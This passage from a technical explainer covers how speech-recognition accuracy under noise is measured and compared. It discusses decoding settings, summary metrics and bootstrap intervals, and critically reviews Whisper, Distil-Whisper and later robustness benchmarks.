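A recogniser that writes a transcript piece by piece needs a rule for choosing each piece, and the same model can give very different results with different rules. In greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable next piece. Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts, often five, and returns the best one overall. A setting called temperature adds randomness. At zero, decoding is greedy, and at higher values the program sometimes chooses less probable pieces.

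OpenAI combined these methods for long recordings. Its procedure starts at temperature zero and checks the resulting text. An average log-probability below −1 means that the model gave its own text a low probability, and compression by a factor of more than 2.4 suggests repetition. If either occurs, the procedure raises the temperature by 0.2 and tries again, up to a maximum of 1.0, a method called temperature fallback. The procedure treats a segment as silent only if the average log-probability is low and the probability that the segment contains no speech is at least 0.6.

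Noise lowers the log-probability, so fallback is likely to run more often as the SNR drops. The two ends of a degradation curve may then come from different decoding procedures, and the results at the noisy end can change from one run to the next. The silence rule may also discard real speech in heavy noise, which would show up as deletions. The tester can keep the temperature at zero so that others can reproduce the comparison. If the product under test uses fallback, the tester can repeat the noisiest runs to measure how much the WER varies.

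On seven sets of long recordings, OpenAI's full procedure lowered Whisper's average WER from 11.0% with greedy decoding to 10.0%. Beam search accounted for 0.4 points of the reduction, although it increased errors on two of the sets. The effects were much larger in the 2025 experiments by Barański and colleagues, who added sounds before, after and underneath clean speech.

| Processing | WER |
|---|---|
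| None | 112.0% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 75.4% |
| Whisper's option to skip silences over 20 seconds | 53.7% |
| Silero speech detector | 10.8% |
| Silero, then removal of loops and common invented phrases | 9.4% |

Before Whisper received the audio, the speech detectors cut out the parts they classed as non-speech. The better detector lowered the WER by about 100 points, so a published WER for "Whisper in noise" means little without the detector settings. These figures come from files with long gaps, and a detector would change the WER much less on ordinary test-clean utterances.

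In the same study, raising the number of beam search candidates from one to five increased the share of files with detected inventions from 19.5% to 28.2% when there were sounds only around the speech. The share with loops stayed at about 15%, but the share with common invented phrases tripled to about 15%. OpenAI introduced beam search to reduce loops, and these results suggest it doesn't prevent other inventions.

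Poor decoding settings can also exaggerate the gap between two models. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) first measured a character error rate of 103.6% for Whisper Small on speech from people with a motor speech disorder. The clips averaged 2.4 seconds, but the settings allowed 200 tokens for each, which left ample room for loops. Beam search, a block on repeated phrases and an output limit tied to clip length cut the error rate by 26 points. The same changes cut it by less than five points for versions of the model trained on such speech, because those versions already seldom looped. A noise test could exaggerate the gap in the same way, since the weaker recogniser is likely to loop more at low SNR.

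### Four ways to summarise a curve

Readers often want one number for each recogniser instead of a whole curve. Testers commonly use these:

- **Absolute rise:** the noisy WER minus the clean WER, or WER degradation.
- **Ratio to clean:** the WER at a given SNR divided by the clean WER.
- **Mean WER:** the average over all the SNRs in the test.
- **50% point:** the SNR at which the WER reaches 50%.

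The absolute rise is the noisy WER minus the clean WER, and the ratio is the noisy WER divided by the clean WER, so the two can rank recognisers differently. A recogniser that goes from 1% to 5% has a rise of four points and a ratio of 5, while one that goes from 5% to 10% has a larger rise, five points, but a ratio of only 2. The ratio can make a recogniser that is accurate in quiet look worse because it divides by a small clean WER, so a report that gives the ratio should also give the clean WER.

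Heavy noise affects the mean WER more than light noise does, because it produces larger WERs. When Shah and colleagues average over many kinds of damage, they divide each score by an estimate of how much the damage lowered the sound quality. Errors in mildly damaged audio then count for more, so the average depends less on the worst conditions. However, the result is no longer a percentage of words, and it depends on the software that estimates quality.

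The 50% point is close to the speech reception threshold that hearing researchers use, which is the SNR at which a listener gets half the words right. The two differ when there are insertions, since a recogniser with a WER of 50% that includes 10 percentage points of insertions has got 60% of the words right.

### Two invented recognisers

The table gives WERs for two invented recognisers, A and B, with the same noise and the same mixtures.

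| SNR | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 30 dB | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 20 dB | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 10 dB | 12.0% | 7.0% |
| 0 dB | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| −10 dB | 90.0% | 70.0% |

A has fewer errors at 40 and 30 dB, and B has fewer from 20 dB down. Straight lines between the measured points cross at about 25.6 dB. The same method gives the 50% points, both of which lie between 0 and −10 dB:

A: −10 × (50 − 45) / (90 − 45) = −1.1 dB

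B: −10 × (50 − 25) / (70 − 25) = −5.6 dB

B can therefore tolerate about 4.4 dB more noise, or nearly three times the noise power, before its WER reaches 50%. The next table uses the WER at 40 dB SNR as the clean WER.

| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER at 40 dB | 2.0% | 2.7% | A |
| Mean WER from 40 to 20 dB | 2.8% | 3.0% | A |
| Mean WER over all six levels | 25.9% | 18.5% | B |
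| Absolute rise at 30 dB | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | B |
| Absolute rise at 0 dB | 43.0 points | 22.3 points | B |
| Ratio to clean at 0 dB | 22.5 | 9.3 | B |
| 50% point | −1.1 dB | −5.6 dB | B |

Which recogniser has the better mean depends on the levels tested. Over all six levels, 90% of the gap between the two means comes from 0 and −10 dB. Stopping at 20 dB would rank A first, and adding −5 dB would make B's lead look larger.

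At 30 dB, B has the smaller rise even though A still makes fewer errors, because A starts from a lower WER and so its WER can rise further. The ratio of noisy to clean WER exaggerates this effect. At 0 dB, A makes 1.8 times as many errors as B, but its ratio is 2.4 times as high. Both measures describe sensitivity to noise, but someone choosing a recogniser needs the WER itself at the SNRs where they will use it.

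In a quiet office at 30 dB, A makes four fewer errors per 1,000 words than B, so it would suit someone who dictates only there. At 10 dB, A makes 50 more. For a user who works only at these two levels, B is the better choice if more than about 7% of the words are spoken at 10 dB.

The 50% points are less exact than they look, because the test has no level between 0 and −10 dB. If B's WER at −5 dB were 52% instead of the 47.5% on the straight line, its 50% point would move from −5.6 to −4.6 dB. An extra run at −5 dB would replace the interpolated value with a measured one.

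### Confidence intervals and paired comparisons

A different set of sentences would have given slightly different WERs. The bootstrap estimates how much they would vary, using only the results already collected:

1. Draw utterances at random from the test set until the sample is as large as the original. The same utterance can come up more than once.
2. Calculate the pooled WER of the sample.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 2,000.
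4. Sort the results and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% confidence interval.

*RIR-Mega-Speech* (Goswami, 2026) used this method on LibriSpeech recordings with simulated room echoes. For 500 utterances with echoes alone, Whisper Small had a WER of 8.0%, with an interval from 6.6% to 9.6%. Adding white noise at 10 to 15 dB raised the WER to 31.0% and widened the interval, which then ran from 27.2% to 34.9%. Noise causes many more errors in some utterances than in others, so a sample that is large enough for clean speech may be too small at low SNR.

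Drawing single utterances assumes that they are independent. In test-clean, 40 speakers contribute about 65 utterances each, and a recogniser that handles one speaker's accent badly will make errors in many of that speaker's utterances. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, recommend drawing whole speakers or conversations instead. They simulated two recognisers with a known difference in WER and errors that were moderately correlated within blocks of 30 utterances. The ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference only 54% of the time, compared with 95% when they drew whole blocks. On real meeting recordings, drawing blocks made the interval about twice as wide.

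*Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes a way to estimate which utterances belong together when a dataset has no speaker labels. Utterances mixed with the same noise recording also form a group, so the tester can repeat the bootstrap with these groups as the blocks and report the wider of the two intervals.

To compare two recognisers on identical mixtures, the tester calculates the difference in WER within each bootstrap sample, so that much of the effect of a hard sentence cancels out. In Goswami's comparison of clean and echoing speech, the echoes raised the WER by 2.5 points on 1,500 utterances, with a paired interval from 2.1 to 3.0. Treating the two results as unrelated would have made the interval about 1.7 points wide instead of 0.9.

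The two recognisers' separate intervals can overlap even when one recogniser is reliably better on the same files, so overlap is not a sound test of whether they differ.

The same samples can give intervals for the mean, the 50% point and the SNR where two curves cross. For each sample, the program draws one set of speakers, uses it at every SNR and recalculates these values. Suppose the paired difference between A and B has a standard error of 0.25 points in mild noise. The interval for A's lead is then 0.2 to 1.2 points at 40 dB, where the lead is 0.7, and −0.1 to 0.9 points at 30 dB, where it is 0.4. The tester could say that A is better at 40 dB, but not whether the curves cross above or below 30 dB.

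## The Whisper test of 2022 and its repeat on Distil-Whisper

OpenAI's *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* devotes one paragraph and one figure to comparing Whisper with 14 other recognisers in white noise and pub noise. Whisper did best in heavy pub noise, but the test can't show why.

### The recognisers and the set-up

Each recogniser transcribed LibriSpeech test-clean with white noise or the toolbox's pub recording added, at SNRs from 40 dB down to −10 dB. The researchers set the noise level according to the power of each utterance. They downloaded the 14 competitors from Hugging Face in September 2022, so the results apply to recognisers of that period.

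All 14 models compared with Whisper were trained at least partly on LibriSpeech. Twelve used it in pre-training, fine-tuning or both. Pre-training teaches a model general patterns from a large amount of audio, often without transcripts. Fine-tuning then teaches it a task, here transcribing speech, from a smaller set of transcribed recordings. The other two models, from the chip company NVIDIA, were trained on a mixture of datasets that includes LibriSpeech. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts collected from the internet, but not on LibriSpeech's training set.

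The recognisers also differ in design. All of them have an encoder, which turns sound into a series of numerical vectors. Some also have a decoder, which generates the transcript piece by piece from the vectors and the text generated so far. The table groups the 15 recognisers by family and gives their WERs on test-clean without added noise.

| Family | Models | Text decoder | WER without added noise |
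|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Conformer | 2 | A small one in the first model | 1.5%, 2.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5 | No | 1.8%, 2.6%, 2.7%, 3.3%, 6.0% |
| HuBERT | 2 | No | 1.9%, 2.0% |
| SpeechBrain | 2 | Yes | 2.1%, 3.0% |
| Whisper Large-v2 | 1 | Yes | 2.7% |
| S2T | 2 | Yes | 3.3%, 3.6% |
| UniSpeech-SAT | 1 | No | 5.7% |

Seven competitors start with a lower WER than Whisper, and one starts level with it. The figure's only Whisper curve is for the best model in the family, probably Large-v2, since the researchers updated their results to that model except where they note otherwise.

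### What OpenAI reported

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 40 dB, many of the 14 competitors had a lower WER than Whisper. All 14 lost accuracy quickly as the noise grew, and all did worse than Whisper in pub noise at SNRs below 10 dB.

The claims about white noise are weaker. The main text doesn't give an SNR below which Whisper leads in white noise. According to the figure's caption, which covers the plots for both noises, the LibriSpeech-trained models lose accuracy faster than Whisper, and Whisper beats the NVIDIA models below 10 dB. A model can lose accuracy faster than Whisper and still have a lower WER, so the written findings don't establish that Whisper beat all 14 competitors in white noise below 10 dB.

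The caption is also imprecise about mild noise. It says that "NVIDIA STT models" performed best there and that a model fine-tuned only on LibriSpeech came second, so only one of the two NVIDIA models can have come first. The WERs without added noise are consistent with this. NVIDIA's larger model has the lowest, at 1.5%, while its smaller one, at 2.1%, has a higher WER than three models fine-tuned on LibriSpeech.

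OpenAI published the results of the noise test only as plotted curves. The appendices give WERs for 14 English test sets, none of them with added noise, so readers can only estimate the noise test's WERs by eye from the plots. The 2023 conference version of *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* moved the test to an appendix without adding a table.

Neither version gives the starting point in the pub recording, the mixing code or the decoding settings for the noisy files. If the researchers used the toolbox's function, they mixed every utterance with the same opening seconds of the recording. Decoding settings also affect WER, which for Whisper Large-v2 on clean speech was 2.7% with greedy decoding and 2.5% with beam search and temperature fallback. The difference could be larger at low SNR.

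The curves have no confidence intervals, so 10 dB is only a rough guide to where Whisper takes the lead. Whisper did better than all 14 competitors in heavy pub noise, but these comparisons are not independent, because they all used the same restaurant recording and the same 40 readers. If that recording happens to suit Whisper, it would favour Whisper in all 14 comparisons.

### Training data, size and the decoder

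OpenAI's researchers took the result as a sign of Whisper's robustness, which they link elsewhere in the paper to its large and varied training data. This is plausible, because audio from the internet includes many kinds of room, microphone and background sound, and a model trained on it has to produce the right words despite them. But Whisper differed from its competitors in several ways, and the noise test didn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

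The paper's results on other datasets are better evidence that training data matters. One of the wav2vec 2.0 Large models and Whisper Large-v2 both have a WER of 2.7% on test-clean. On 13 other English test sets, the wav2vec 2.0 model averages 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. The gap is especially wide on CHiME-6, which consists of recordings from dinner parties, where the WERs are 65.8% and 25.5%. NVIDIA's smaller model, which was trained on many types of speech but far less of it than Whisper, gets 30.5% there. Varied training data could therefore explain most of the gap between wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper on CHiME-6. However, NVIDIA's model also has a different design, and noise is only one of the difficulties in the recordings.

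Model size alone probably does not explain Whisper's better results in pub noise. Whisper Large-v2 has 1.55 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the larger HuBERT model has about a billion. That HuBERT model also learned from some 60,000 hours of audiobooks before fine-tuning, yet it did worse than Whisper in pub noise below 10 dB. This is also evidence against the idea that a large amount of any audio is enough, although most of HuBERT's audio had no transcripts, whereas Whisper's had them.

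OpenAI's researchers suspected that the decoder was partly responsible. It works like a language model that also has access to the sound, so when noise hides a word, it can use the rest of the sentence to choose a likely one. The researchers wrote that it was unclear how much of Whisper's benefit came from training the encoder, the decoder or both. They suggested testing this by training a version of Whisper without a decoder, or by adding a language model to an existing encoder such as wav2vec 2.0's.

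The noise test shows that a decoder alone is not enough to match Whisper in heavy pub noise. The two SpeechBrain models and the two S2T models all have decoders, and all four did worse. But their decoders were trained on far less text than Whisper's, so a decoder with more training might still help a great deal.

Whisper may also have had an advantage because its training data included text from the books in test-clean. OpenAI removed overlapping transcripts from the training data for the test sets it considered most at risk, but it names only TED-LIUM 3. The competitors were also trained on audiobooks, so any advantage may be small, but it can't be estimated from the published curves.

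OpenAI could have used models it already had to tell some of these explanations apart. Its researchers had trained medium-sized Whisper models on different fractions of the full dataset to study the effect of data size.

| Hours of training audio | Average WER on 12 English datasets |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

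These models have the same design and size and differ mainly in the amount of training data, but the paper has no noise curves for them. If the 54,486-hour model had matched the full model in pub noise at 0 dB, the last 600,000 hours could not have been the reason for Whisper's lead. The smallest subset is only about 3.5 times the size of LibriSpeech's training set but presumably has the variety of the full collection, so good results in heavy noise from the model trained on it would have pointed to variety rather than quantity.

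### The repeat on Distil-Whisper

In *Distil-Whisper*, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) repeated the noise test on two smaller, faster versions of Whisper. They had made these at Hugging Face by knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher".

1. They copied the teacher's whole encoder into the student and froze it, so that training could not change it.
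2. They kept only two layers of the teacher's decoder, the first and the last. For the student of Whisper Large-v2, this cut the decoder from 32 layers to two and the total from 1.55 billion parameters to 756 million.
3. They had Whisper transcribe about 21,000 hours of speech from nine public datasets, and discarded utterances where its transcript differed too much from the original one.
4. They trained the student's short decoder to produce Whisper's transcripts and to match the probabilities that Whisper gave to each possible next piece of text.

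Distil-Whisper's training data included LibriSpeech's 960 hours, whereas the Whisper models in the original test had not been trained on that dataset. Only Distil-Whisper's decoder could benefit from this, because its encoder was frozen.

Gandhi and colleagues again mixed test-clean with white noise and the toolbox's pub noise, and set the noise level from each utterance's power. They compared their two students with 14 other models, eight of them trained on LibriSpeech, and included the original Whisper models. By default, they used greedy decoding and OpenAI's normaliser.

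At 40 dB, many models had lower WERs than the students, including Whisper models and models trained on LibriSpeech. In heavier noise, the students' WERs rose less than those of the LibriSpeech-trained models and came close to Whisper's, especially in pub noise below 10 dB. The researchers attributed this similarity to the encoder the students share with Whisper.

Their paper also plots the noisy WERs without tabulating them, which makes "approached" hard to interpret. Without added noise, the large student has a WER of 3.6% on test-clean and its teacher 3.2%, a gap of 0.4 points. The gap for the medium-sized pair is 0.8 points. These gaps leave little room for the curves to get closer in absolute terms, so "approached" probably refers to the ratio between the WERs, or to how the curves look beside the much steeper ones of the LibriSpeech-trained models. Curves can also converge in extreme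 noise because every recogniser gets almost everything wrong.

Combining the two papers' curves is risky because their scores differ even on clean speech. OpenAI reports a WER of 2.7% for Whisper Large-v2 with greedy decoding, while Gandhi and colleagues measured 3.2% for the same model on the same test set. Differences in software or settings can therefore shift WER by half a percentage point without added noise.

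### How much the shared encoder explains

The repeat is good evidence that Whisper doesn't need a deep decoder to tolerate noise. Gandhi and colleagues report that removing 30 of the 32 decoder layers did not bring the student's curve much closer to those of the LibriSpeech-trained models, as it should have if Whisper's performance in pub noise depended on all 32.

The Distil-Whisper result is weaker evidence that the encoder alone accounts for the robustness to noise, because the student's decoder also came from Whisper. Its two layers started as copies of Whisper's, and it was trained to imitate Whisper's output. It may therefore have kept much of Whisper's ability to predict an obscured word from the rest of the sentence. A more decisive test would combine Whisper's frozen encoder with a decoder trained only on LibriSpeech, or with no decoder at all, as OpenAI's researchers had suggested.

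Another experiment in the same paper favours the encoder, though it used no added noise. Gandhi and colleagues varied the number of layers and measured the average WER on three datasets they left out of the training data.

| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 (the original Whisper) | 5.3% |
| 32 | 16 | 5.4% |
| 32 | 8 | 6.0% |
| 32 | 4 | 6.5% |
| 32 | 2 | 7.4% |
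| 16 | 2 | 10.5% |

Removing 30 decoder layers added 2.1 points to the WER, and then removing 16 encoder layers added another 3.1. The encoder's depth therefore matters for unfamiliar speech. Testing the model with 16 encoder layers in noise would show whether depth matters more when the speech is noisy.

Results on speech recorded in noisy places are mixed. On CHiME-4, for which people read newspaper sentences to a tablet in such places, the large student had a WER of 14.0% and its teacher 11.8%. The student made about 18% more errors despite having an identical encoder. On FLEURS, a set of read sentences not designed to test noise, it made 48% more errors than the teacher. Its higher error rate on CHiME-4 may therefore come from a general weakness of the shorter decoder rather than a particular difficulty with noise.

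Two recognisers with the same encoder can also make different mistakes and still have similar WERs. On four sets of long recordings, the large student had an average WER of 11.6% and its teacher 11.7%.

| Error type | Whisper Large-v2 | Large student |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Substitutions | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Deletions | 4.5% | 4.2% |

Distil-Whisper inserted fewer unspoken words than Whisper but got more of the spoken ones wrong. The decoder must be responsible, because the two models have the same encoder. The same pattern may hold in noise, but the published noise curves don't separate the error types.

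Even if the encoder does account for most of Whisper's noise tolerance, the repeat does not show how the encoder acquired it. The tolerance could have come from the variety of the training audio, the amount of it, or the encoder's size, and all the students started with the encoder already trained. The repeat therefore does little to test OpenAI's explanation that the tolerance comes from the training data. It also used the same pub noise, so the findings still depend on a single restaurant recording.

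### The ready-mixed files

The Distil-Whisper team also published its noisy recordings on Hugging Face, as *librispeech_asr-noise*. The dataset contains white-noise and pub-noise versions of the test set at 11 SNRs, from 40 to −10 dB in steps of 5 dB, with about 2,620 clips at each level. It also contains both noisy versions of a validation set, used for trying out settings before the final test, with about 2,700 clips at each level.

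These files can fill some of the gaps in the papers. A tester can recover the noise with the same subtraction that checks a mixture's SNR. If the pub noise in two utterances starts with the same sounds, the team used a fixed starting point. The recovered noise also shows whether the team included pauses when it measured the speech level. These checks would settle both questions for the repeat, but not for the original test, because OpenAI may have mixed its files differently.

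Anyone can also run other recognisers on the same audio. Two of the wav2vec 2.0 models from the 2022 test would make a useful pair, because they have the same design and size and were fine-tuned on the same transcribed speech. One was pre-trained only on LibriSpeech, while the other, called "robust", was also pre-trained on telephone calls, volunteers' recordings and many more audiobooks. Their WERs without added noise are almost equal, at 2.7% and 2.6%. If the robust version makes far fewer errors at 0 dB, the difference must come from the pre-training audio, although this comparison can't show whether the variety or the amount of that audio matters more.

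## Results with other noises and newer models

The evidence for Whisper's lead in heavy pub noise comes from one restaurant recording and from recognisers available in 2022. Later researchers tested more kinds of noise and newer recognisers, and found that how the recognisers rank depends on the noise.

### Speech Robust Bench

Shah and colleagues built a much wider test, with 114 scenarios that include accents, dinner parties, room echoes, changes of pitch and speed, and audio that an attacker has altered to cause errors. For environmental noise, they took random clips from ESC-50, MUSAN, WHAM! and MS-SNSD, another collection of everyday sounds. They added either these clips or white noise to LibriSpeech test-clean, TED talks and audiobooks in other languages.

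The paper's main text lists 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB for environmental noise, but the settings in its appendix are 0, 10, 20 and 30 dB. The difference matters because Whisper beat all its competitors in pub noise only below 10 dB. Only the appendix's range includes a level that low, 0 dB, which would probably contribute most of the errors. Subtracting the clean speech from the published noisy files would show which range was used.

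The table shows how much the noise raised WER on test-clean, averaged over the four levels. The appendix labels these figures as normalised for sound quality, but they appear to be plain percentage points, because dividing the appendix's figures for accents and dinner parties by the paper's quality estimates gives the normalised scores in the main text.

| Recogniser | Clean WER | Rise in environmental noise | Rise in white noise |
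|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1.6% | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Canary-1B | 1.7% | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Whisper Large-v2 | 3.9% | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Whisper Medium | 3.9% | 2.4 points | 3.3 points |
| HuBERT XL | 2.1% | 11.1 points | 16.3 points |

Whisper Large-v2's WER rose least under environmental noise, but it still reached 5.9%, against 4.2% for Parakeet and 4.7% for Canary, both NVIDIA recognisers. Formatting may explain part of that difference, because Shah and colleagues only lowercased the texts and removed punctuation. With its own normaliser, OpenAI measured a WER of 2.7% for the same model on clean speech. If Whisper started from 2.7%, the same rise would put it level with Canary.

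Whisper Large-v2 was the most robust recogniser across all the non-adversarial scenarios, with an average normalised score of 13.0 (lower is better). Parakeet RNN-T scored 15.0. Canary scored 17.5, although it is newer than Whisper and ranked first on the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time, while Whisper ranked tenth.

Two of the nine categories in the average are noise, and they account for only about 3% of Whisper's lead over Canary. Special effects and room acoustics account for 57%. Canary was particularly sensitive to echoes and to changes in speed and pitch. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that Whisper copes with a wider range of damage than Canary, but not that it is clearly better in added noise.

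### Model size and training data

The five multilingual Whisper models are useful for studying the effect of model size because OpenAI trained them all on the same 680,000 hours of audio. The figures are again increases in WER on test-clean.

| Whisper model | Parameters | Rise in environmental noise | Rise in white noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 13.8 points | 17.4 points |
| Base | 74 million | 6.6 points | 11.0 points |
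| Small | 244 million | 4.0 points | 5.4 points |
| Medium | 769 million | 2.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Large-v2 | 1,550 million | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |

Going from Tiny to Medium cut the increase in WER from either noise by more than 80%. Doubling the size from Medium made almost no further difference. Shah and colleagues found that larger models were also more robust in the Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, but not in the HuBERT family. White noise raised WER by 16.3 points for HuBERT XL and 9.1 points for HuBERT Large, although XL has three times as many parameters.

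The researchers also compared recognisers by hours of training audio and found only a minor influence on robustness. That comparison counts every hour equally, whatever the kind of audio. HuBERT XL and Parakeet CTC 1.1B are similar in size and were trained on 60,000 and 64,000 hours, but environmental noise raised HuBERT's WER by 11.1 points and Parakeet's by 3.0. The difference in hours is too small to explain that gap. Most of HuBERT's hours were audiobooks without transcripts, whereas Parakeet learned from transcribed speech. The kind of data may not explain all of the gap, because the models' designs differ too.

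Three versions of wav2vec 2.0 Large give a closer comparison, because they share a design and learned to transcribe from the same LibriSpeech recordings.

| Audio used before fine-tuning | Rise in environmental noise | Rise in white noise |
|---|---|---|
| 960 hours of audiobooks | 14.4 points | 28.2 points |
| About 60,000 hours of audiobooks | 9.2 points | 17.1 points |
| About 63,000 hours, including telephone calls and volunteers' recordings | 10.2 points | 15.1 points |

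More audio helped a great deal, but the more varied collection had no consistent advantage over audiobooks alone. The second model was also trained on transcripts that a recogniser had produced, which could have hidden a benefit from variety. Even the best of the three lost several times as much accuracy as Whisper Medium or Parakeet, so more pre-training of this kind was not enough to match them.

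### Languages, men and women

Noise raised WER more for Spanish than for English in the benchmark. With environmental noise, the WER of Whisper Large-v2 rose by 2.0 points on LibriSpeech and 7.4 points on Spanish audiobooks. For Canary, the rises were 3.0 and 9.6 points. The paper describes this language gap as much greater for Whisper than for Canary, but these figures show gaps of similar size.

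Whisper's WER rose by only 2.6 points on German audiobooks and 3.5 on French ones, which makes it doubtful that the recognisers are simply weaker outside English. The Spanish recordings may have more difficult voices or more background noise already in them, so a test in several languages needs comparable recordings as well as the same added noise.

Shah and colleagues compared women and men by taking the base-2 logarithm of the women's WER divided by the men's. A score of 1 means the women's WER was twice the men's, and a negative score means the men's was higher. On average, the recognisers did worse for women on LibriSpeech and the Spanish audiobooks, and worse for men on TED talks, Common Voice and recorded meetings.

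These scores don't isolate the effect of noise. Suppose women have a WER of 4% and men 2% in clean speech, and noise adds two points to each. The WERs in noise are then 6% and 4%, which gives a score of 0.58 even though noise raised both equally. A few unusual speakers could also reverse the result on the TED talks, where the test set has only ten men and six women. Comparing the rise in WER for each group, with confidence intervals based on whole speakers, would give better evidence.

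### White noise compared with recorded places

Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, added either white noise or DEMAND recordings of an office, a café and traffic to Common Voice speech in English, Italian and German at a range of SNRs. They ran versions of Whisper, QuartzNet and several Conformer recognisers without retraining them or cleaning up the audio first. Larger models were generally more robust. The abstract gives no ranking of the recognisers for either kind of noise, so it is unclear from the abstract whether their order changed between the two.

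In Shah and colleagues' results, the order of the models did change with the type of noise. Of four models (two Whisper models, Canary-1B and Parakeet RNN-T), Whisper Large-v2 had the smallest rise in word error rate under environmental noise and the largest under white noise. A tester who used only white noise would have concluded that Whisper Large-v2 was the most sensitive to noise of the four.

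*ASR Systems Under Acoustic Challenges*, an earlier study of the same three languages by Katkov, Liotta and Vietti, shows that the best recogniser can vary by language under white noise too. A Conformer recogniser did better than Whisper Large-v3 in Italian and German but worse in English. The Conformer may have had an advantage because it was trained on Common Voice, which also supplied the test recordings.

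That study set the noise by amplitude rather than SNR, so louder speakers had a higher SNR. Its curves therefore can't be compared directly with those from tests at fixed SNRs, and differences in loudness between the three sets of recordings could affect the comparison of languages.

In the 2026 study, Katkov and colleagues found recognition more stable in Italian and German than in English. They suggest that the more regular spelling of those languages may be the reason. Spanish spelling is also very regular, yet Shah and colleagues found larger losses in Spanish than in English. This suggests that regular spelling isn't enough to keep recognition stable, but it doesn't rule out the explanation, because the two teams used different recordings.

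Katkov and colleagues also estimated how much speech remained audible in each mixture. They used glimpse proportion, the share of small time-frequency patches in which the speech stands out from the noise. If hardly any such patches remain, a high WER reflects the loss of usable sound more than a weakness of the recogniser, but if there are many, a better recogniser might have got the words right.

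### Several noises at the same SNR

Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026), in *Oído*, show how much the type of noise matters when the SNR stays fixed. Oído is a family of small recognisers that run on a microcontroller costing about five dollars. Its developers mixed 300 test-clean utterances with DEMAND recordings of a car, a kitchen, a living room and a cafeteria, and also made babble from four LibriSpeech voices. The table includes two versions of Oído that produce text by different methods, and three other small recognisers.

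| Condition | Oído transducer | Oído CTC | Moonshine Tiny | Whisper Tiny.en | Vosk Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.5% | 3.5% | 4.3% | 5.6% | 9.1% |
| Car, 5 dB | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Kitchen, 5 dB | 3.3% | 4.7% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 12.4% |
| Living room, 5 dB | 4.2% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.9% | 15.1% |
| Cafeteria, 5 dB | 7.2% | 9.5% | 12.2% | 12.3% | 24.7% |
| Babble, 10 dB | 8.4% | 10.9% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 36.7% |
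| Babble, 5 dB | 25.9% | 27.6% | 37.3% | 35.9% | 70.9% |

At 5 dB, car noise added less than 0.3 points to Oído's WER, while cafeteria noise added 4.7 to 6.0 points and babble more than 20. The type of noise can matter more than a 5 dB difference in signal-to-noise ratio. Every recogniser made more errors in babble at 10 dB than in cafeteria noise at 5 dB, although the cafeteria noise was about three times as strong relative to the speech.

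Car noise is mostly low-frequency, so a mixture at an overall SNR of 5 dB can leave the higher frequencies of speech almost clean. The researchers attribute the larger increase in errors under cafeteria noise to competing speech. Competing speech is probably part of the reason, but the test did not include speech-shaped noise or a reversed recording to separate its effect from those of spectrum and changing loudness.

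The 300 utterances contain about 6,000 words, so a difference of 0.1 points is about six words. The small effects of car noise are therefore uncertain, and so is the ranking of Moonshine and Whisper in cafeteria noise. The effect of babble is far too large to be due to sampling chance, but the cafeteria result still depends on noise from one place.

Oído also provides a small test of how much knowledge of language helps in noise. Its developers added a language model trained on public-domain books to the CTC version, which lowered the WER by 0.2 points in clean speech, 0.9 in the cafeteria at 5 dB and 2.9 in babble at 5 dB. The larger gains in noise support OpenAI's suggestion that a recogniser can use the rest of a sentence to recover words hidden by noise. But the test sentences, like the language model's training text, come from books. On recorded meetings without added noise, the same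 language model raised the WER slightly, from 20.2% to 20.4%.

### Training on noisy speech

A version of Oído that transcribes while the speaker is still talking lost much of its robustness when its developers fine-tuned it on clean audiobooks. They then trained it for 8,000 more steps with noise, music and babble from MUSAN and simulated room echoes. Its average WER over 14 conditions, including clean speech and echoes, fell from 12.0% to 9.0%. When the model could process the whole utterance at once, the average fell from 8.9% to 6.2%. Because the design stayed the same, these results are stronger evidence that noisy training data helps than comparisons between unrelated recognisers are. Some of the gain could come from the extra training itself.

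Training a recogniser on noisy speech can make it less accurate in quiet. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) compares versions of Whisper trained on clean and noisy speech in Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia. These are the results for Whisper Tiny in Javanese.

| SNR | WER after clean training | WER after noisy training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.4% | 65.1% |
| 20 dB | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| 10 dB | 72.2% | 73.2% |
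| 5 dB | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| 0 dB | 101.5% | 90.9% |
| −5 dB | 128.8% | 100.5% |
| −10 dB | 148.9% | 108.6% |
| −20 dB | 121.8% | 108.6% |

Training with noise lowered WER at 5 dB and below but raised it by 4.7 points on clean speech. The WER of the model trained on clean speech fell as the SNR dropped from −10 to −20 dB, probably because the model produced fewer extra words once the speech had almost disappeared, rather than because it recognised more words correctly.

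These error rates are high even without noise, so the result may not hold for a recogniser that already handles the language well. In the same study, larger Whisper models lost less accuracy, and training with noise again helped most at low SNRs.

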